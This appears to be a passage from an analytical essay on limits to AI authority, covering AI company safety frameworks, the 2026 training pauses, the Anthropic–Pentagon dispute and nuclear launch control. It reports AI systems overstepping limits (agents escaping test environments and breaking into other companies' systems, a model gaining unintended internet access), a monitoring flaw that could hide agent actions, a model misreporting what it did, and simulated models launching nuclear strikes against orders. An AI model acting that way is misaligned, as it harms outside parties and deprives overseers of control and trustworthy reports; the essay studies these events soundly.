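The part of version 3.0 closest to delegated authority concerns "high-stakes sabotage" by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The first such systems will probably be inside AI companies. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that these systems will not carry out sabotage, probably by restricting their access, monitoring them and reviewing their code. It expects to meet that standard but commits only to reporting on its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. Anthropic could therefore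 drop an approval rule for its internal agents without breaching that commitment, as long as its next report disclosed the change.

### Competitor clauses compared

The old and new policies both make Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals. They differ in what Anthropic does when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the second version, Anthropic kept to its safeguards unless it found a rival without them. Under version 3.0, it delays to put stronger safeguards in place only if it finds that its rivals have them or that it is well ahead.

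Suppose Anthropic has three rivals, each with an 80% chance of keeping comparable safeguards, and a 50% chance of being able to establish whether any given rival does. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the rivals as independent. Under the old clause, the limit holds unless Anthropic finds at least one rival without safeguards, so it holds 73% of the time. Under the new clause, the limit holds only if Anthropic can confirm that all three rivals have safeguards, which happens about 6% of the time.

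If every company followed the older rule, all of them would begin with restraint and continue until one defected, like the payment firms in the repeated game. Under the newer rule, each might wait for evidence about the others, and none would begin. Anthropic tries to avoid this by publishing what it does, so that competitors have something to match, and it starts from the safeguards it already has.

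OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

The April 2025 text also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a system with such capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are looser. They state that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole field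 adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these on paper, because they require a public announcement and a minimum standard. But the minimum is low if the rival has almost no safeguards. The test of overall risk is also easier to pass once someone else has created the danger, because it counts only the additional risk.

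The clause may not last in this form. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. California and the European Union have also begun to regulate some of what the framework covers. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with these new requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework still covered practices that go beyond them.

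### The argument over version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its pledge to pause and followed through, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

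This is a good argument against a promise that nobody intends to keep, but a promise can restrain even a company that would probably break it, because breaking it has consequences. Williams and Freund concede that releasing a model in breach of the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also concede that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not get the same reaction.

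*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. It calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because the company can change it at any time. It adds that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, Anthropic's own plans fall short wherever they require less. Anthropic could reply that its restraint alone would not make the industry safe, but that would not explain why it should do less than its share.

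Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's valuation, which was about $4 billion when Anthropic made the pledge, $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge and $965 billion three months later. The blog does not claim that one caused the other, and the dates are weak evidence for it, since anything Anthropic did late in this period would coincide with a high valuation. A statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is better evidence that competition mattered. The blog quotes him telling *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

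Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI tightened its practices six months later, but only after a series of accidents, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether the fear was justified.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later emerged that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests (The Korea Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). These were failed safeguards rather than defections, and two of the companies stopped work in response.

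| Company | What it stopped or held back | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare models for deployment | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run using that method | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; reported 31 August |
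| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; shelved in late September |

OpenAI took its August measures because of the Hugging Face attack and a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra had no part in the attack but performed so well at cybersecurity that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company therefore stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes", as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date the largest run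 restarted. Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access, which its developers had meant to block. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the July attack had been insufficient. OpenAI ended that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). The restriction on tools makes the pause a limit on authority as well as capability, because a model without tools can produce text but cannot act on other systems.

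OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents escaped and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

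The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the case closest to delegated authority. The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks with little human involvement, but in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits. OpenAI still expects to use its investment by training later GPT-6 models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

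### Did rivals follow, and did OpenAI lose ground?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so this does not show that either was responding to the other. OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on its own repairs and tests and set no condition about what competitors did. Similarly, two payment firms might both stop their agents after losing money, without either doing so to reward the other's restraint.

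A rival would have had trouble matching the September pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A company that had also stopped, and waited for the announcement before resuming, would have paused alone for 22 days, twice as long as OpenAI's own pause.

The pauses were too short to show much about what companies lose by holding back. If OpenAI's closest competitor had been six months behind, as the follower is in Gan's model, an 11-day pause would have shortened OpenAI's lead by about 6%. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest training run restarted.

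The lasting burden may be greater. The new safeguards add 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company whose computing power doubles every six months would grow by that much in about seven weeks. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements slow the release of models, and said that the company would keep pausing training or holding models back when it needed more time. No published comparison shows how many customers or how much revenue OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. A rival's gains that autumn would not show this either, because the accidents themselves may have driven customers away.

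Anthropic's value rose roughly a hundredfold while its pause pledge was in force, but the pledge never made it pause. Its growth is therefore not evidence of how much a pause would have hurt the company, though people sometimes take it as proof that caution is good for business.

### Why did the companies hold back?

The agents mostly harmed outsiders, but OpenAI bore some of the harm itself. Florida, which was already suing the company, asked a court to require additional safeguards before OpenAI developed any new models. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government website, and the company apologised and agreed to send an executive to a committee hearing. In the formula used earlier, publicity and legal action raised *s*, the share of the harm that the firm bears itself, so even an entirely selfish company might have paused at that point.

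OpenAI restricted its work on Astra after a preliminary assessment, before the model was known to have harmed anyone, which is some evidence of concern for other people. But OpenAI did not notify the government of the June breach in Australia until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. An organisation concerned mainly with the victim would probably have been quicker, though a large backlog of incidents could also explain the delay.

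Self-interest is enough to explain why OpenAI shelved the release. An agent that acts without permission and then misreports what it did harms the paying customer, who can leave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to protect people from this kind of error. We cannot infer from this decision whether OpenAI would have held back a model that served its customers perfectly and harmed only other people.

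Reputation could support restraint even where a company suffers no direct loss. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. If he is right, a firm that restrains itself alone is less exposed than in the payment model, because it loses some sales but gains employees.

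His evidence is an anecdote from an interested party. The 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic's are better evidence of imitation, although writing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. thezvi also objects that a company that stays in front to set an example gives its rivals a reason to build faster.

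Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His examples, listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include the delayed release of its Mythos model, strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Pentagon over military use. The blogger accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

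A company's motive would be clear only if it gave up something valuable even though the harm would have fallen only on strangers, nobody would have found out and no law applied. Outsiders almost never see such a case. They therefore cannot tell from the 2026 record whether companies acted out of concern for others or fear of lawsuits and lost customers, and the companies probably had more than one motive.

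### Authority inside the companies

While developers tightened the limits on models in testing, at least one delegated more of its own research to AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. In September Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which cites the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average. If a colleague needed ten minutes to review one engineer's daily output in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take seven and a half hours. Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to keeping a person in charge of that review.

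In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy that would keep people in charge of developing its frontier models. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legal "speed limits" on AI systems that design their own successors, and says that Anthropic has begun to follow his principles voluntarily. Keeping people in charge would be a real limit on AI authority in research, where the gains from delegating could compound.

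Competition may soon test Anthropic's limits on itself. In its prospectus of 2 November, the company expected to reach its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress imminently. A revised version eight days later treated the threshold as already reached, though mainly because of what the company expected from future models, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August indicates that the threshold had changed since February. Under version 3.0 of the company's policy, reaching it calls for comprehensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of the Risk Reports. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have already contained the risk. The company also warned investors that its measurements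 of the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

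## What happens when a military customer rejects a supplier's limits?

A supplier's limits bind only the customers that accept its terms, and few customers can refuse as forcefully as the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. In early 2026 the department rejected two limits that Anthropic had placed on its Claude models. Anthropic could change its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own, but these limits depended on the customer's agreement.

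One of the supplier's two limits ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human decision. This directly limits AI authority. The other ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. It restricts how the system is used more than its authority, since officials could approve every search themselves and still watch the whole population.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

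The two sides agree on most of the history, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always contained the two bans. Anthropic could not technically enforce the bans or see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a breach.

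In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum that made "any lawful use" a required term in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

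Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department gave itself six months to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

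### What the rivals accepted

The department had other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had each received an award with the same $200 million ceiling in the summer of 2025. OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and xAI had also agreed to lawful use on classified systems. Google's models later went onto classified networks too. Under the January memorandum, any new contract with these companies should contain the same clause.

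OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. The excerpts it published bar its models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban did not depend on what the law or the department required. The two kinds of term give the same answer today in many cases, but they can diverge later:

| Situation | Anthropic's fixed bans | A term tied to law and policy |
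|---|---|---|
| Department policy requires a person to approve an attack | No autonomous attack | No autonomous attack |
| The department drops that requirement, and no law imposes it | No autonomous attack | Autonomous attack allowed |
| No law addresses a new method of mass surveillance | No such surveillance | Surveillance probably allowed |
| Models become reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Ban stays until Anthropic agrees to lift it | The government decides |

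The sides were still arguing about this difference on 4 March, when Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, that they were very close to a deal. The only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with", apparently in the clause on surveillance. The first wording plausibly forbids collecting data unless a law authorises it, while the second may allow it unless a law forbids it. The choice matters most where no law addresses the collection, and Amodei had argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

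Under its agreement, OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers and ran its own safeguards there. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI could reply that a safeguard it runs itself is worth more than a promise the department could have broken without Anthropic knowing. Which arrangement restrains the department more depends on what OpenAI's safeguards block and whether OpenAI would keep them if the department objected.

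### Who should set the limit?

Anthropic's case on weapons rested on reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that his company knew how its models fail. A manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. But this argument would not apply to a model that was reliable enough, and a better model might be. The department and its cloud providers also test each Claude model before using it, so they have evidence of their own.

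Concerns about reliability explain the surveillance ban less well. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But the main reason for the ban gets stronger as models improve, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty if a mission depends on it and it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. This would not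 work in an emergency, because an officer with ten seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call.

This is a strong argument against letting a company rule on individual operations, though Amodei denied wanting to, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy. The argument is weaker against a ban that both sides know about before they sign, because the department can plan around the ban or buy elsewhere, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The principle that officials set military policy also does not oblige any particular company to supply the means.

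Neither side's position protects everyone affected. A person wrongly identified as a target is not a party to the contract, so they cannot enforce its terms. Elections give some protection to Americans under surveillance but almost none to civilians abroad.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the bans would not have blocked any use it had planned, which makes the dispute odd. The department may have wanted to keep the option for later, or objected to any supplier having a say.

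### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two laws differ.

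| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
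| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and ban on contractors' dealings set aside | Exclusion from the department's systems and contract work upheld |

Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department's only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. A supplier that openly enforces its terms is not an adversary planning sabotage, so the designation failed. Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

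Katsas read the broader law as covering even a supplier with good intentions. In his view, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse some tasks, whatever its reason. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the point about delivered models, which was that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic could train new refusals into them. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied.

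According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin's order describes how Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

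The difference between the laws explains why one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found none. Their findings differ partly because they judged different acts. A failed negotiation over terms leads fairly naturally to cutting Claude out of military systems, but not to forbidding a military caterer from buying a Claude subscription, and only Lin reviewed the order that did that. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so the two courts seem to disagree about his reasons.

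Henderson thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the law do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that the supplier that replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the Secretary's demands or be called a security threat. National Law Review suggests that the reasoning could extend even to a software company that is merely able to cut off a customer for not paying.

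Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that the government's appeal against Lin's first order, issued in March, was still open in another appeals court in October.

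### Substitutes

Even a complete court victory would not have restored the two limits. Lin's March order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products (Associated Press, *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic*, 2026), and in August she repeated that the department was free to choose its supplier.

A customer will accept a supplier's limits if it would lose more by switching to a rival. Suppose that, over the life of a contract, the department values Claude without limits at 100 and the best rival at 90, and that switching would cost 15. The department will then accept limits that reduce Claude's value to it by up to 25. If the rival's model becomes as good as Claude, that figure falls to 15. Once the department has switched, switching back would also cost 15, so even without limits Claude would have to be worth 15 more than the rival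 to win the work back.

MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation* reports Michael's statement that by July the department had completed roughly two-thirds of its switch from Claude and was putting OpenAI's and Google's models onto classified networks with minimal disruption. He had a strong incentive to say that the change was going well, and no independent comparison shows whether the new models do the work as well as Claude did. The government expected to finish the transition only at the end of September, which suggests that the substitutes were good but took time to put in place.

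Anthropic's next model, Mythos, provides some evidence that an agency may deal with a supplier it has called a security risk if it cannot get the same thing from a rival. When the company announced Mythos in April, the model's strength in cybersecurity was hard to find elsewhere. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos within weeks. This doesn't show that the agency would have accepted the two bans, since defending computer networks requires neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance.

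A military customer would find it much harder to escape a limit that every capable supplier imposed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers supplied the replacements. If Hegseth was right that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, OpenAI and Google did not defect, because they had never shared the limit.

### Punishment

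An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms takes its business elsewhere. If the military had done only this, Anthropic would have lost at most about $100 million a year, which it could easily afford. But the government could do much more. Hegseth's original order covered every company that sells to the military, including Amazon and Google, which Anthropic named in court as affiliates. Read literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from two of its most important partners.

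Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation and noted that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion. But Lin had blocked the widest measures within a month, so that growth does not show that government punishment is harmless. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld would, on its own, have hurt a supplier that earned half its revenue from the military far more than it hurt Anthropic.

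The exclusion lasted throughout the litigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it while the case continued, reasoning that one company's financial loss mattered less than court interference with military supplies during a war. By the time the court ruled on the merits, the department had almost finished replacing Claude.

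The government can punish a supplier by excluding it only if good substitutes are available. Lin found Hegseth's two threats contradictory, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since a customer without good substitutes can try to compel the supplier instead. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same bans, the department could not have excluded all four companies without giving up the best models, but it might still have tried compulsion.

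The government's treatment of Anthropic may also discourage suppliers from checking whether a customer keeps its word. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model has few ways to detect a breach other than asking. After the American operation in January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a crisis.

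### Google's weapons pledge

Google gave up a similar limit without any public ultimatum. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed those exclusions. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead the technology's development.

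This explanation fits the argument that competition weakens limits, but it is also the most respectable reason a company could give for wanting military customers. The pledge had lasted more than six years. For most of that time, Google probably gave up little by keeping it, because the Pentagon was not yet buying general-purpose AI models on a large scale.

Google's restraint did not stop Maven, the project that had prompted it. Other contractors continued the work, and the Pentagon was still using a targeting system of that name at the time of the Minab strike in 2026. Google's later decision to drop its pledge may not have changed much either. It left Google free to offer a replacement for Claude, but the Pentagon could have bought from OpenAI and xAI even if Google had kept the pledge.

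## Have states agreed to limit the authority they give to AI?

A government that refuses a supplier's limits on AI may still set its own. States have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since the 1950s, when they had to decide who or what could launch them if their leader was dead or unreachable.

### Nuclear launch authority

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if an enemy attacked and there was no time to reach him. The reasons for and against this arrangement, known as predelegation, are much the same as those for and against delegating authority to AI.

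If only the president can order retaliation, an enemy may escape it by killing him and cutting communications in the first minutes, which gives the enemy a reason to strike first. Predelegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, removes that reason but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. In January 1961 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the White House. Kennedy left the predelegation in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

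The Soviet Union responded to the same fear with Perimeter, a partly automatic system that entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system that the leadership could switch on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the leaders and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version with no officers and rejected it.

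An incident in September 1983 shows why the officers mattered. A Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

A human check can prevent most accidental nuclear wars while weakening deterrence very little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose sensors falsely report an attack once every 20 years on average. A fully automatic system would then have about a 5% chance each year of starting a nuclear war by accident. An officer who recognises 95% of false alarms reduces this to 0.25%. She might also fail to retaliate in one real attack out of five, which lowers the chance of retaliation from 100% to 80%. But an enemy that would gain 10 from an unanswered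 strike and lose 1,000 from an answered one is deterred as long as the chance of retaliation is above about 1%.

A state therefore has reasons to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch whatever its rivals do. In the formula used earlier for a firm, *s* is close to 1, because an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation against the country that launched. Leaders also don't want to lose command of their own weapons, whether to an officer or to a machine.

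Experiments with language models suggest another reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2024 in which five models made military or foreign policy decisions for imaginary states. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These were games with invented states and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would do this in real use.

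Battlefield weapons are a harder case. A drone that picks the wrong target may kill a foreign civilian, and the army that sent it bears little of that loss. The army does bear the loss if the drone attacks the army's own soldiers, so it has some reason to limit what drones do by themselves, but less than it has to keep a person in charge of nuclear missiles.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

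The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so an officer might comply by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary of the rules, in a letter quoted by DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), weapons must also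 work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

Some weapons need an extra review by senior officials, once before development and again before deployment:

| Weapon | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects the targets and the weapon attacks only those | No |
| A supervised system that defends a crewed ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles | No |
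| An autonomous weapon that attacks people | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

Congress has made these waivers harder to keep secret. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records a provision in the annual defence act on notifying Congress of them. But a notice to Congress does not reassure a rival state unless somebody publishes it.

A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, an operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This may be current practice, but the directive does not require it. Under its own policy, the department could deploy a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, provided the weapon passed the reviews.

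The directive also covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole "kill chain", the software and procedures that lead from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise, software could propose hundreds of targets a day to officers who have no time to examine them. The officers would still make the formal decision, and the weapon that carried out the attack might need no special review.

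These rules are now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. Gallego (2026) had asked the department how it would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. He was worried about friendly fire as well as harm to civilians, and friendly fire should concern even a government with no interest in foreign civilians.

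A new doctrine on selecting targets, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, suggests where the policy may be heading. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also says that the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require completely autonomous systems.

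This passage in the doctrine resembles the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies but is looser. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, whereas the doctrine mentions only adversaries' advances, which an army can always find. However, the passage describes a possible future, authorises nothing, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The department says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

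Existing rules limit AI only if someone applies them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a rival would still be unwise to infer from the published guidelines how much authority American systems have.

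### What have the United States and China agreed?

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It committed the United States to little that was new, since its 2022 nuclear policy already required a person in the loop for such decisions. The statement was probably sincere, because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and so neither gave up anything it valued.

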